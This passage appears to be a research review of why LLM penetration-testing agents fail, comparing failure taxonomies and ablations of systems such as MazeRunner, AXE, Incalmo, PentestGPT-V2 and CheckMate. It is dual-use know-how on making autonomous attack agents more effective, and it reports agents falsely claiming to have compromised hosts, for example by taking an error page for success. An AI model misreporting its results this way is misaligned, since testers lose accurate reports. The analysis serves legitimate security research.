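Across the four combinations, successes fell from 46 to 23. The targets stayed the same, so differences in their difficulty cannot explain the drop. But missed services may not explain all of it, because some hints also helped the agent choose and carry out the attack.

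A model's training data may also provide hints. Auto-Pen-Bench includes a simple agent, which solved 22 exercises with GPT-5 but at most 10 with any of the other three models. Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen the published solutions, which use the same agent. GPT-5 may also suit the agent better. Testing on new targets would rule out prior exposure to the solutions, whereas removing the hints from the instructions would not.

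## Comparing the published classifications of failure

Yu and colleagues found faulty exploits in 81% of the failed runs they audited, while Guan and colleagues attributed 47% of the failed attempts in the Toronto experiment to faulty exploits or tool settings. The two studies used different agents and targets, but they also used different rules for labelling a failure. Other teams have used yet other rules.

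### Naming the cause of a failed run

The MazeRunner study by Li and colleagues included 60 runs by three systems: MazeRunner itself, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and PentestGPT-V2, an autonomous successor to PentestGPT. In four runs, the system gained full control of the target machine. The researchers read the logs of the other 56 and gave each run one or more of five labels. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

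| Label | What the agent did | MazeRunner (17 runs) | Claude Code (20 runs) | PentestGPT-V2 (19 runs) | All (56 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Pursued a wrong or imaginary line of attack despite having enough clues | 5 | 11 | 13 | 29 |
| Clue forgetting | Lost a password, port or other finding | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Premature abandonment | Found a workable attack but gave it up too soon | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
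| Code or payload failure | Ran an exploit that did not work | 9 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Information retrieval failure | Could not find necessary information, such as the right CVE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Planning errors were the most common overall. On a Windows machine called Garfield, MazeRunner focused on well-known attacks and never tried the unusual one that would have worked. But MazeRunner had fewer planning errors than the other two systems and more faulty exploits. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that more of its runs reached the stage where exploits can fail because it planned better. A higher share of faulty exploits therefore does not necessarily mean that a system writes worse exploits.

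The definition of failure also affects all the shares. In 15 of the 56 runs, the agent broke into the machine but gained only an ordinary user's rights. A study that accepted any kind of access would count those runs as successes.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses failures on a narrower task, trying to confirm a vulnerability report by exploiting the flaw. Software projects receive more of these reports than their maintainers can check. The AXE system is given the application's source code, the suspected type of weakness and its location in the code. One agent plans the attack, another reads the code and a third sends the requests, all running on GPT-4o.

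AXE exploited 12 of 40 known web vulnerabilities in at least one of five runs. Without the source code and the details from the report, it exploited only 4. A single agent with the same information as AXE exploited 7.

Two of the researchers examined 25 of the 28 unsolved cases, leaving out three that did not suit the method. For each case, they decided which of AXE's agents had gone wrong first. It was the planner in 19 cases, the agent that sends requests in 4 and the code reader in 2. They then looked for causes in that agent's part of the log and often found more than one.

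| Cause | Cases out of 25 | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the vulnerability | 15 | Wrong assumptions about logins and permissions (6) |
| Choosing the wrong part of the application | 11 | Wrong entry point (10) |
| Unmet preconditions | 11 | Ignoring a required login or role (5) |
| Faulty payload or request | 6 | Wrong values (4) |
| Inefficient control loop | 5 | Repeating a failed action (4) |

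In one case, the attack required changing the application's settings first. The server's replies indicated that the current settings blocked it, but the planner kept ordering the same direct attack. Sajadi and colleagues attribute this failure to both a missing step and a wrong entry point. In another case, AXE sent malformed requests, received no confirmation and concluded that the application's defenses were blocking them.

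Specialised tools made some of these errors rarer. Sqlmap tests web applications for database flaws and builds the payloads itself. According to Sajadi and colleagues, it substantially reduced payload errors where the agents had consistently failed to write the right input. Dirb, which finds pages by trying likely addresses, helped agents that were struggling to find an entry point. Neither tool helped with misread vulnerabilities or missing preconditions.

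These observations come from the logs, not from a comparison with and without the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. AXE ran dirb at the start of every case and still chose a wrong entry point in 10 of the 25 failures. Sqlmap may partly explain the low count of payload errors. Five of AXE's 12 successes were attacks on databases, where sqlmap is most useful, and any case that succeeded because of sqlmap is not counted among the failures.

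### Recording where a run stopped

Researchers can record the last stage that an agent completed instead of the cause of its failure. In a 2026 conference poster, *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama did this for attacks on compiled programs that handle memory incorrectly. They tested Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.6) and Codex (running on GPT-5.3) on 28 challenges from recent hacking competitions. Each agent had up to three one-hour attempts per challenge.

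Most of these attacks need an intermediate step called an address leak. Operating systems load the parts of a program at random memory addresses, so the attacker has to make the program reveal one of them. Two experts read the logs of the failed runs and agreed on the last stage each run had completed. The table shows the number of challenges in which an agent reached each stage in at least one attempt.

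| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw | 27 | 26 |
| Demonstrated the flaw | 26 | 26 |
| Leaked an address | 15 | 18 |
| Gained the necessary control over memory | 12 | 19 |
| Solved the challenge | 11 | 16 |

The agents nearly always found the flaw, but often got no further than demonstrating it. The stage at which an agent stopped does not explain why it stopped, so Fujiwara and colleagues also looked for patterns in the logs. In one common pattern, the agent tried to go directly from the flaw to full control without first leaking an address. It then had no valid address to put into the attack, and the program crashed. The invalid address is a wrong parameter, but it results from a plan that left out the leak.

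In the other pattern, triggering the flaw silently damaged the program's records of its memory. Later steps then failed for reasons the agent could not see, and it kept retrying them.

Some runs stopped only because time ran out. When the researchers doubled the limit to two hours, Claude Code solved 16 challenges instead of 11, and Codex solved 23 instead of 16. For eight of the hardest challenges, they also gave each agent the logs of its own failed attempts, and success per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. The last stage an agent completes is therefore a poor guide to what it can do with more time or with logs of its earlier attempts.

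An older analysis gives examples of failures but no counts. In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested their academic system, PentestAgent, on 67 targets with known vulnerabilities. It succeeded on 74% of them with GPT-4 and 61% with GPT-3.5. It also broke into six of 11 practice machines. Most failures occurred while it was gathering information or carrying out the exploit.

When gathering information, PentestAgent sometimes recognised a web server but not the vulnerable component running on it, such as PHPMailer, a library for sending email. Exploits failed for three reasons. Some required information that the system lacked, such as a password, and others required a person to do something by hand, such as uploading a file through a web page. In other cases, the model made something up. For example, it might write a faulty command, conclude that the exploit had a bug and start debugging it, even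 though the exploit worked. Even a perfect choice of exploit and parameters would not have made up for a missing password or upload function, so those failures are limits of the system or the task more than mistakes by the model.

### The categories side by side

The next table sorts the categories by the four errors from the invented host and adds a column for lost information and poor planning. It includes the groups from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, which separates missing tools and knowledge from problems of planning and memory. A dagger (†) marks a category that fits more than one column.

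| Study | Missed service | Wrong exploit selection | Wrong parameters | Lost state or poor planning | False success | No good fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | – | Wrong component† | Wrong component†; faulty exploit construction†; tool misuse | Faulty exploit construction†; drift; repeated steps within a run; repeated mistakes across runs | Faulty success check | False assumptions about the environment; failure to collect the evidence |
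| Guan and colleagues | Missed port or service; superficial look at the service; failure to locate the component† | Failure to recognise the weakness; attack on the wrong vulnerability | Failure to locate the component†; faulty exploit or tool setup† | Faulty exploit or tool setup† | – | Service damage from an earlier attempt; failure to gain administrator rights |
| Li and colleagues, MazeRunner | Planning error†; information retrieval failure† | Planning error†; information retrieval failure†; code or payload failure† | Code or payload failure† | Planning error†; clue forgetting; premature abandonment | – | – |
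| Sajadi and colleagues | – | Misreading the vulnerability; wrong part of the application† | Wrong part of the application†; faulty payload or request | Unmet preconditions; inefficient control loop | – | – |
| Shen and colleagues, PentestAgent | Failure to recognise a component | – | Made-up commands or values† | Made-up commands or values† | – | Missing knowledge; need for a person |
| Fujiwara and colleagues | – | – | Skipped stage† | Skipped stage†; hidden side effects | – | Last completed stage |
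| *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* | Misread output or knowledge gap† | Misread output or knowledge gap† | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | Forgotten context; premature commitment; too much or too little exploration; broken chains of steps | – | – |

Several daggers come from page addresses. An agent that sends a suitable exploit to the wrong page of the right website has attacked the wrong target, but it has also set a wrong parameter, because the path to the page is a parameter. Attacks with missing steps also fit two categories. Yu and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both count them as faulty exploits, although they could equally count as poor planning. MazeRunner's "planning error" is the broadest category, because it covers misidentified targets, unsuitable attacks and plans that drift off course.

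Only Yu and colleagues have a category for false success. Sajadi and colleagues used an external program that checked each attempt and gave AXE the result, and Guan and colleagues checked from outside whether the agent really controlled a host. These checks stop an agent's mistaken claims from inflating the success rate, but they also keep those claims out of the list of failure causes. Li and colleagues include unfounded assumptions of success among their signs of an invalid command, but not among their labels for failed runs. The dashes in the false-success column therefore do not mean that the agents judged their results correctly.

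The column for missed services depends just as much on the design. AXE received the location of the flaw, so it could not fail by missing a service.

### One failed run, two sets of labels

A hypothetical run on the invented lab host shows how the labels differ. The agent's default scan misses the backup program on port 47310. The agent spends some time on the web server, then scans every port and finds the program. It correctly reads the release as 3.1 and picks the matching Metasploit exploit, but it enters the office address as the return address, so no session opens.

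The agent then downloads a valid script for the same vulnerability, which can read files without a return connection. The script stops because the attacking machine lacks a software library it needs. Finally, the agent sends its own request to the backup program, receives an error page and reports that it has compromised the host.

An analyst can work through this run with five questions. The last two columns apply the definitions of two studies.

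| Question | Answer for this run | Yu and colleagues' labels | Guan and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent see the service and identify it correctly? | Yes, after a second scan | None | None |
| Was the chosen vulnerability present? | Yes | None | None |
| Were the procedure and parameters right? | No, the return address was wrong | Faulty exploit construction or tool misuse | Faulty exploit or tool setup |
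| Did the environment match the agent's assumptions? | No, a library was missing | False assumption about the environment | None |
| Did the agent check the result? | No, it took an error page for success | Faulty success check | None |

The order of the questions matters because nobody can judge an exploit's parameters if the target lacks the vulnerability. The question about checking the result applies to every run.

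This run gets at least three labels under Yu and colleagues' scheme but only one under Guan and colleagues'. In a hundred identical runs, the share of failures labelled as a false assumption about the environment would be 100% under one scheme and zero under the other.

The run's failure also had more than one cause. The exploit would have opened a session if the return address had been right, and the script would have read the file if the missing library had been installed. Either repair would have been enough, so anyone applying a rule that allows only one cause has to pick between them. With a proper check at the end, the agent would have known to keep trying, or the tester would at least have received an accurate report, though the check alone would not have got the agent in.

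### Choices that change the shares

Four of the studies counted failures that involved a badly written or badly configured exploit.

| Study | Failures analysed | Share with a faulty exploit | Average labels per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 291 | 81% | 4.4 |
| Guan and colleagues | 608 | 47% | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, MazeRunner | 56 | 38% | 1.3 |
| Sajadi and colleagues | 25 | 24% | 1.9 |

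Part of the spread comes from how many labels annotators may give each failed run. If they may give only one, a faulty exploit isn't counted when they consider another error more important. The percentages also depend on whether they are calculated from failed runs or from all labels assigned. Faulty exploits make up 81% of Yu and colleagues' failed runs but only about 19% of their labels. For AXE, the figures are 24% and 13%.

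Chance could also explain the gap between AXE and MazeRunner. AXE's rate is especially uncertain, because six cases out of 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 43%.

#### First error or last

Sajadi and colleagues looked for causes only in the part of the log where a run first went wrong. If AXE's planner chose the wrong page and another agent later sent it a malformed request, the request should not count as a cause. This rule favours early errors of judgement over late errors of execution, and probably explains some of AXE's low share of faulty exploits. It also makes the planner's 76% less surprising, since the planner acts at the start of every cycle. Fujiwara and colleagues' stages favour late errors instead, because they record how far a run eventually got.

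Even researchers who look for the first error define it differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) marked the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an agent on the lab host runs a default scan and never scans the remaining ports. The default scan is the earliest error that causes the failure, but failure becomes inevitable only when too little time is left for another scan. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this choice by allowing several steps to share responsibility.

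#### Causes and symptoms

Repetition may cause a failure or result from another error. An agent that has picked the wrong component can repeat a useless attack for hours. Yu and colleagues label both errors, though the repetition might never have begun if the agent had picked the right component. Their 67% figure for repeated steps therefore doesn't measure how many failed runs would have succeeded if agents had been prevented from repeating steps.

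Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. To build the collection, researchers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs by general-purpose agents and kept only the runs that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the runs are simpler than real ones, where several errors may interact.

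#### Human and model annotators

In the Toronto experiment, a language model chose the reason for each failure. Models can grade security work well when the questions are specific. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to break-ins, had three models grade the agents' work against a fixed list of criteria. Their scores agreed closely with a security expert's, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones).

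The results were less impressive on penetration tests. In *PentestJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) had models answer yes-or-no questions about an agent's attacks on Game of Active Directory, the practice network that Happe and Cito used, such as whether the agent had stayed away from a forbidden machine. The best model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines the share of a judge's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Human experts of similar skill agreed completely when they graded the same run.

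Naming a cause is evidently harder, even for people, since Yu and colleagues' annotators disagreed with each other. High scores for model judges on specific questions are therefore weak evidence that they can identify causes. Guan and colleagues' fixed set of reasons made the task easier for their model, but it forces unusual failures into familiar categories. Sajadi and colleagues report complete agreement between their two annotators, but only after discussion, so the figure does not show how often they initially disagreed.

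#### Errors that the agent repaired

On the lab host, the agent's first scan missed the backup program, but a second scan found it. Neither scheme labels this error, but counts from command logs include errors that the agent fixed a moment later.

The lists of causes also leave out successful runs, so readers can't tell whether an error that is common in failed runs is less common in successful ones. Yu and colleagues found that agents made false assumptions about the environment in 56% of failed runs. If agents also made them in half of their successful runs, that figure would do little to explain the failures. Successful runs do contain errors; for example, 7 of the 79 commands MazeRunner used to take over a Linux machine were invalid.

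## Experiments that remove a cause of error

Researchers test which errors stop an agent from compromising its target by changing one part of the system, repeating the same tasks and seeing which failures disappear. Often, they instead remove a part from a finished system and see which failures appear, a method called ablation.

### Failures of execution and failures of planning

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues ran five existing systems, including the original PentestGPT, VulnBot and Cochise, on three sets of targets. The first, XBOW, has 104 web-security exercises that typically take one to three steps. The second has 13 practice machines, which the agent must take over completely. The third is Game of Active Directory, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several of its five hosts.

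Two of the researchers read 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and sorted them into two types. In a *Type A* failure, the agent describes the right attack but cannot carry it out because it lacks a tool or knowledge. In a *Type B* failure, the agent has what it needs, as its earlier tool calls show, but it forgets what it has found or spends its effort on the wrong thing.

| Type | What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
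|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgotten findings | 18% |
| B | Early commitment to one line of attack | 16% |
| B | Exploring at length without ever moving on to an attack | 12% |
| B | Broken chains of steps | 12% |

Type A failures (tools and knowledge) account for 42% of the total and Type B failures (planning and lost information) for 58%, but the mix depends on the task. Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of failures on XBOW to Type A and 79% of failures on Game of Active Directory to Type B.

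They argue that ordinary engineering can fix Type A failures. To test this, they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it had lacked, and its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. They say this 41% relative improvement confirms the prediction.

This result gives only limited support to the claim that better tooling could resolve 68% of the failures. PentestGPT failed on 73% of the tasks without the documentation, and adding it raised the score by 11 percentage points, which is about one failure in seven. Resolving 68% of the failures would have raised the score to about 77%. Some shortfall was to be expected, since documentation cannot replace a program that is not installed, and fixing one error may only expose the next.

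A fuller remedy did better but still left most of the failures. Deng and colleagues gave a plain agent running on GPT-5.2 a searchable documentation library and structured interfaces that check the input to each of 38 tools before it runs. The agent's XBOW score rose from 54% to 68%, so about 30% of the failures disappeared. Classifying a failure as "Type A" therefore identifies what visibly went wrong in a run, but doesn't establish that the run would have succeeded with better tools.

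### What a newer model fixes by itself

PentestGPT gained more from a newer model than from the documentation. Its score on XBOW was 27% with GPT-4o and 42% with GPT-5.

The other systems improved too, and the differences between them shrank. The five systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the best and worst fell from 12 percentage points to 9, or from 44% of the worst score to 22.5%. Deng and colleagues conclude that many designs make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT, for instance, summarises tool output because early models could take in only a little text.

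On the 13 practice machines, the evidence for this is mixed. Deng and colleagues report that the range across systems narrowed from 4–6 machines taken over with GPT-4o to 7–8 with GPT-5. But those ranges exclude Cochise, which took over four machines with either model. With Cochise included, the range widened from 4–6 to 4–8. Excluding it may be reasonable because its designers built it for Active Directory, but the convergence then applies to four systems.

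The harness still affected scores. Deng and colleagues later built PentestGPT-V2, which scored 85% on XBOW with GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode. Four older systems running on the same model scored between 50% and 61%.

### Knowing when to give up

Deng and colleagues trace Type B failures to a single cause, agents' inability to tell how hard a line of attack will be. An agent that doesn't know whether success is three steps away or thirty has no good reason to stop.

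PentestGPT-V2 estimates the difficulty of each line of attack from four signals: the likely number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, the share of the model's context window already used, and the record of past attempts. If a line looks hard, the system gathers more information or abandons that line. The model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked the options in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The system therefore uses these estimates only to compare lines of attack.

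In their introduction, Deng and colleagues report that difficulty estimates cut the Type B failure rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. They describe no experiment behind this result, and it is unclear what the percentages measure. The new rates cannot both be shares of the remaining failures, because 42% for Type A and 27% for Type B add up to only 69%. Perhaps 31 of every 100 previously failed runs now succeeded, in which case Type B would still make up 39% of the remaining failures.

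Their ablation is better evidence. Each row of this table adds one part to the system in the row above, and all rows use GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode.

| System | XBOW tasks solved | Practice machines, out of 13 | Active Directory hosts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool interfaces and documentation | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and a new search method | 77% | 11 | 3 |
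| With a separate record of findings | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on the short web tasks and not at all on the Active Directory network, as expected from the distinction between the two types. But there are only five hosts, so each gain in the last column comes from a single machine. The size of each gain may also depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts.

The third row combines two changes, the difficulty estimates and a new way of searching through possible attacks. A comparison on 30 tuning runs partly separates their effects. The system completed 73.8% of subtasks when the search penalised difficult lines of attack and 68.4% when it did not. Deng and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty because it worked best on these runs, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

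Giving up on a line of attack early reduces wasted attempts but increases the risk of dropping it wrongly. PentestGPT followed a line for 12.4 steps on average before switching, and PentestGPT-V2 for 5.1. In the tuning runs, the strictest rule for abandoning a line wasted 2.1 attempts on hopeless lines and wrongly dropped 8.4% of lines. The most lenient rule wasted 6.9 attempts and wrongly dropped 1.2%.

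PentestGPT-V2 took over every practice machine except one, where it wrongly abandoned a line of attack. The vulnerable service used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The system identified the service correctly but moved on after three failed attempts. Its signals did not separate hopeless attacks from unfamiliar ones. A limit on repetition can therefore make an agent abandon the right target for a wrong one after repeated failures.

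### Planning in larger steps

The most striking result comes from changing what the model decides. In most systems, the model writes each command. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model instead chooses among five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining higher privileges, searching a host for information and copying data out. Specialised programs without a language model turn each task into commands. Other components keep a record of the network and work out possible routes through it.

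Singer and colleagues arrived at this design after studying how existing systems failed. The best of those systems gave a model a command line and a prompt written with the help of a security expert. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its actions were irrelevant to a working attack. It also carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Tool output also filled up the model's prompt. In one run, a single command added more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

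The main test used 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. Incalmo and the best baseline both ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts per network. Incalmo captured at least one important host or set of data in 37 networks, and the baseline did so in 3. Incalmo succeeded on every attempt in 28 networks, but it captured all the targets in only 9.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo and tested ten models on ten of the networks.

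| Version of Incalmo | Networks with at least one captured target |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9 out of 10, depending on the model |
| Model cannot query the network record or the routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
| No high-level tasks | 0 with every model |

In the version without high-level tasks, the model still had 19 ready-made actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, and it could still query the record. Badly written commands are therefore unlikely to explain the collapse. The models seem to have failed to put many small steps in the right order. This may be because errors compound. If each decision has a 95% chance of being correct, a plan with five decisions is flawless 77% of the time, and one with 50 decisions only 8%.

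Reliable execution was also necessary. When Singer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five kinds of task in place of the specialised programs, Incalmo failed on all three networks they tried. It succeeded on all three when the model took over only the movement between hosts.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the use of high-level tasks matters more than model size. Small models with Incalmo captured a target in nine of the ten networks, while large models with a plain command line did so in two. On a network modelled on the Equifax breach, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied the data from every database, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line got one file.

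That holds for these networks and for the models of 2024 and 2025, but the same team designed both the system and the test networks. The abstraction also changes more than how the model gives orders. It moves a good part of the job from the model into the software, because the components contain expert knowledge and working exploits for known vulnerabilities. The model would have to work out for itself how to exploit a flaw that no component covers.

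In all three of its failures, Incalmo missed services. Some vulnerable database servers were visible only from inside the network, and the model did not infer that a second scan, from a host it had already captured, could find more than the first. Singer and colleagues suggest making the route-finding component account for network boundaries, but they have not tested this.

### Five functions added one at a time

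Huang and colleagues added five functions to three systems that run on GPT-4. The first gave a system's components a shared memory, the second passed structured messages between them, the third checked whether a tool call was needed before making it, the fourth revised the plan after a failure, and the fifth watched the network for events. The table shows the share of subtasks each system completed without them and the gain in percentage points from each function.

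| Function | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Check before a tool call | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Revised plans | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Network monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Revising the plan brought the largest gain for two of the three systems, which fits the other experiments, where planning was also important. Network monitoring was meant to help with attacks that intercept live traffic, where every system had failed completely.

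However, the starting value and the five gains in every column add up to exactly 100%, which Huang and colleagues list as the maximum. They describe no run with all five functions together. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that total in all three columns, so the gains may be the missing percentage points divided among the functions. Real gains would also overlap, because two functions can fix the same failed run. The table is at most a rough guide to which functions matter.

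For these tasks, the simplest remedy was to remove the harness. GPT-4 alone completed 72.7% of the subtasks, slightly more than the best of the three systems with one function added, PenHeal with revised plans, which completed 72.4%.

### A planner that is not a language model

In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe CheckMate, which moves almost all of the planning from the language model to a classical planner. Classical planning is an older branch of artificial intelligence. The planner stores what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what becomes true afterwards (its effects), and it offers only the actions whose preconditions hold.

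Once a scan of the invented lab host had recorded the backup program, for example, a search for exploits against it would become available. The planner would keep that search on its list until the agent had done it, even if the web server looked more interesting.

Traditional planners need to know an action's effects in advance, but a scan's results are unknown until it runs. CheckMate therefore has a language model read the output after each action and translate it into facts for the planner. A language model also ranks the available actions and carries out the chosen one. For many actions, the command's structure is fixed, leaving only values such as the target address to fill in.

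Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 deliberately vulnerable applications, and 88% of its attempts ended with an interactive session on the target. They report an improvement of more than 20% over Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the existing systems. On 20 targets that both could break into, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes, less than half the cost and time of Claude Code. It succeeded in all three repeated runs on every target, while Claude Code did so on 75% of them.

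Researchers gave Claude Code either a searchable library of specialised tools or a structured file for its plan, to test whether something simpler would be enough.

| System | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 minutes |
| Claude Code with a structured plan | $1.11 | 10.6 minutes |
| Claude Code with a tool library | $0.86 | 11.8 minutes |
| CheckMate | $0.56 | 6.9 minutes |

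Every version got into the targets at least once, so this comparison shows savings but no additional successes. It can't show how much of CheckMate's higher success rate on the full set comes from the planner and how much from the prepared actions.

In one case, Claude Code nearly missed a service and then chose its exploits poorly. The target ran an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, on an unusual port. Claude Code's nmap scan failed because the agent lacked administrator rights. It could have requested them, but it gave up on nmap and improvised scans of 100 ports, then 1,000, then a list of common ones. Only a still wider scan found the service. Claude Code then failed to connect the version number with the most suitable vulnerability and tried two worse exploits. It took 26 steps in all.

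CheckMate needed three steps: scanning every port, confirming the program's version on its web page and running the matching exploit. Claude Code scanned every port in some sessions and only the most common ones in others. A fixed rule to scan every port would remove this source of missed services, though Wang and colleagues did not test that rule separately.

### When a better record helps

Several experiments support keeping findings outside the prompt. Deng and colleagues padded the prompts of three older models with realistic tool output and asked for a specific next step. The models answered correctly about 94% of the time until the text filled 40% of their context limit. Accuracy fell to 78% when the text filled 60% of the limit and to 61% when it filled 80%. Beyond 40%, the most common mistake was ignoring relevant information from earlier in the prompt.

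*APT-Agent* uses a log that records only each attempt's number, its command, and whether it succeeded. This helps the model avoid repeating commands that have failed. The researchers tested the log together with the correction of invented Metasploit paths, on seven vulnerable services of the practice machine Metasploitable 2.

| Version of APT-Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 84% |
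| Without path correction | 71% |
| Without the log | 66% |
| Without either | 54% |

The two parts seem to fix different errors, because removing both caused a loss of 30 percentage points, nearly the sum of the separate losses. Of 53 calls to Metasploit modules, 16 named a module that does not exist, and the system recovered 10 of those calls. APT-Agent also fills in missing mandatory values and checks that the payload suits the target's processor. Such a check is meant to catch mistakes like GPT-4o's ARM payload in Ezetta and Feng's test.

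Li and colleagues ran a similar ablation of MazeRunner with GPT-5.2. Without its separate store of tasks and clues, MazeRunner completed only 58.8% of the subtasks and used about 27% more resources, partly because it explored the same places again. Removing the agent that reviews the work and corrects errors hurt performance even more. But the test covered only five machines, all of which the complete system had already broken into, so the comparison was biased toward finding that removing a component makes results worse.

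The main evidence against adding memory comes from tests of two versions of PentestGPT. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave each version an extra record of what it had already explored. The older version ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and a person entered its commands. The newer one ran autonomously on Claude Opus 4.8. The extra record improved neither version's results, and it nearly tripled the older version's reasoning time per cycle.

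This is unsurprising for the newer version, which solved all three practice machines anyway and never had the forgetting problem that the record was meant to prevent. The older version is more informative because it failed on two of the machines. In the stalled runs that Lovelace and colleagues could review, it had the evidence for a way forward but never turned it into a specific attack, and a longer memory does not help with that.

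These results are compatible because a record helps a system that forgets what it has found, but a second record adds little if the first is adequate. How the system selects from the record also matters, since TermiAgent did much worse with unselected notes.

### Matching remedies to errors

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found the same four components in many systems. Planning is meant to reduce made-up actions, memory to preserve information, tool integration to prevent failed commands, and self-reflection to help the agent recover from a bad strategy. Citing one earlier work, the survey attributes about 19.7% of failures to tool calls. That is less than half of Deng and colleagues' 42% for Type A, which also covers missing knowledge. By either figure, most failures would remain even if the agent's commands were flawless.

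The following table matches remedies to the errors they address and gives the most direct evidence for each.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tool interfaces | Wrong parameters, especially missing values and invented names | *APT-Agent*: 71% to 84% with path correction | Tested |
| Documentation | Wrong parameters, some wrong exploit selection | Deng and colleagues: 27% to 38% of web tasks | Tested |
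| High-level tasks | Irrelevant work and wrong parameters | Singer and colleagues: from no networks to 6–9 out of 10 | Tested |
| Recorded state | Forgotten findings and repeated exploration | *APT-Agent*: 66% to 84%; Lovelace and colleagues: no gain | Tested, with mixed results |
| Limits on repetition | Repeated steps and attacks on the wrong target | Deng and colleagues: 68% to 77% of web tasks | Tested only with a new search method |
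| Full scans, repeated from inside the network | Missed services | Wang and colleagues: one case; Singer and colleagues: three failures | Not tested separately |
| Independent checks of success | False success | No comparison with and without the check | In use, effect not measured |

The evidence is strongest for wrong parameters, which are also the easiest errors for software to detect. Documentation improves individual commands more than whole attacks, which need more than a correct command to succeed. In KaliBench, it more than doubled the share of fully correct commands, but PentestGPT gained only 11 percentage points on complete tasks.

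The obvious remedies for missed services are easy to apply, but nobody has isolated their effect. Researchers could run the same agent with a default scan and with a mandatory scan of every port, on hosts where the vulnerable service uses an unusual port. The difference in failures would show how many occur because the default scan misses the service.

Some systems already check success independently. In the newer version of PentestGPT, ordinary software controls the record and accepts an observation only if the same text appears in real tool output. This keeps invented evidence out of the record, but the model can still misread a real error page as a sign of success. To catch that mistake, the software would have to test the target's state, as AXE's external check does. Even a perfect check might not raise the success rate. In Yu and colleagues' audit, it would have exposed 63 false reports,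 but more runs would have succeeded only if the agents had responded by trying something else.

The California reviewers advise recording where each password came from and where it should work, but this is still only a recommendation. Yu and colleagues propose carrying lessons from one run to the next. This idea has some support from Fujiwara and colleagues, whose agents did much better on hard challenges once they had the logs of their own failures.

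### Testers, attackers and weak harnesses

All of these remedies are dual-use, because software that helps an authorised tester also helps an attacker. Successful Incalmo runs took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees, which is cheap for testers and attackers alike. Singer and colleagues published their code and told the leading model providers about their results so that the providers could add safeguards. They argue that earlier dual-use security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, but their own experiments had no defenders and so cannot show which side gains more.

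The remedies may not help attackers and testers equally. Full scans and checks of success matter more to testers, who want to find every weakness and report it accurately, than to attackers, who need only one way in. Incalmo's main result, at least one captured target in 37 of 40 networks, is closer to a measure of what an attacker needs.

The experiments also show that a model can fail because of its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed every other existing system when it ran in Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues kept the model but switched the harness to OpenInterpreter, the agent no longer identified an exploitable weakness on any target. That test alone would have made the model look nearly useless for penetration testing. Claude Code running OpenAI's smaller o4-mini failed just as badly, so a good harness did not make up for a weaker model either.

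Safety restrictions can hide a model's ability in the same way. Singer and colleagues could not test GPT-5 because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. Lovelace and colleagues excluded early runs that were interrupted before Anthropic approved their access for security research. Counting those runs as failures would have made Claude Opus 4.8 look less capable than it was.

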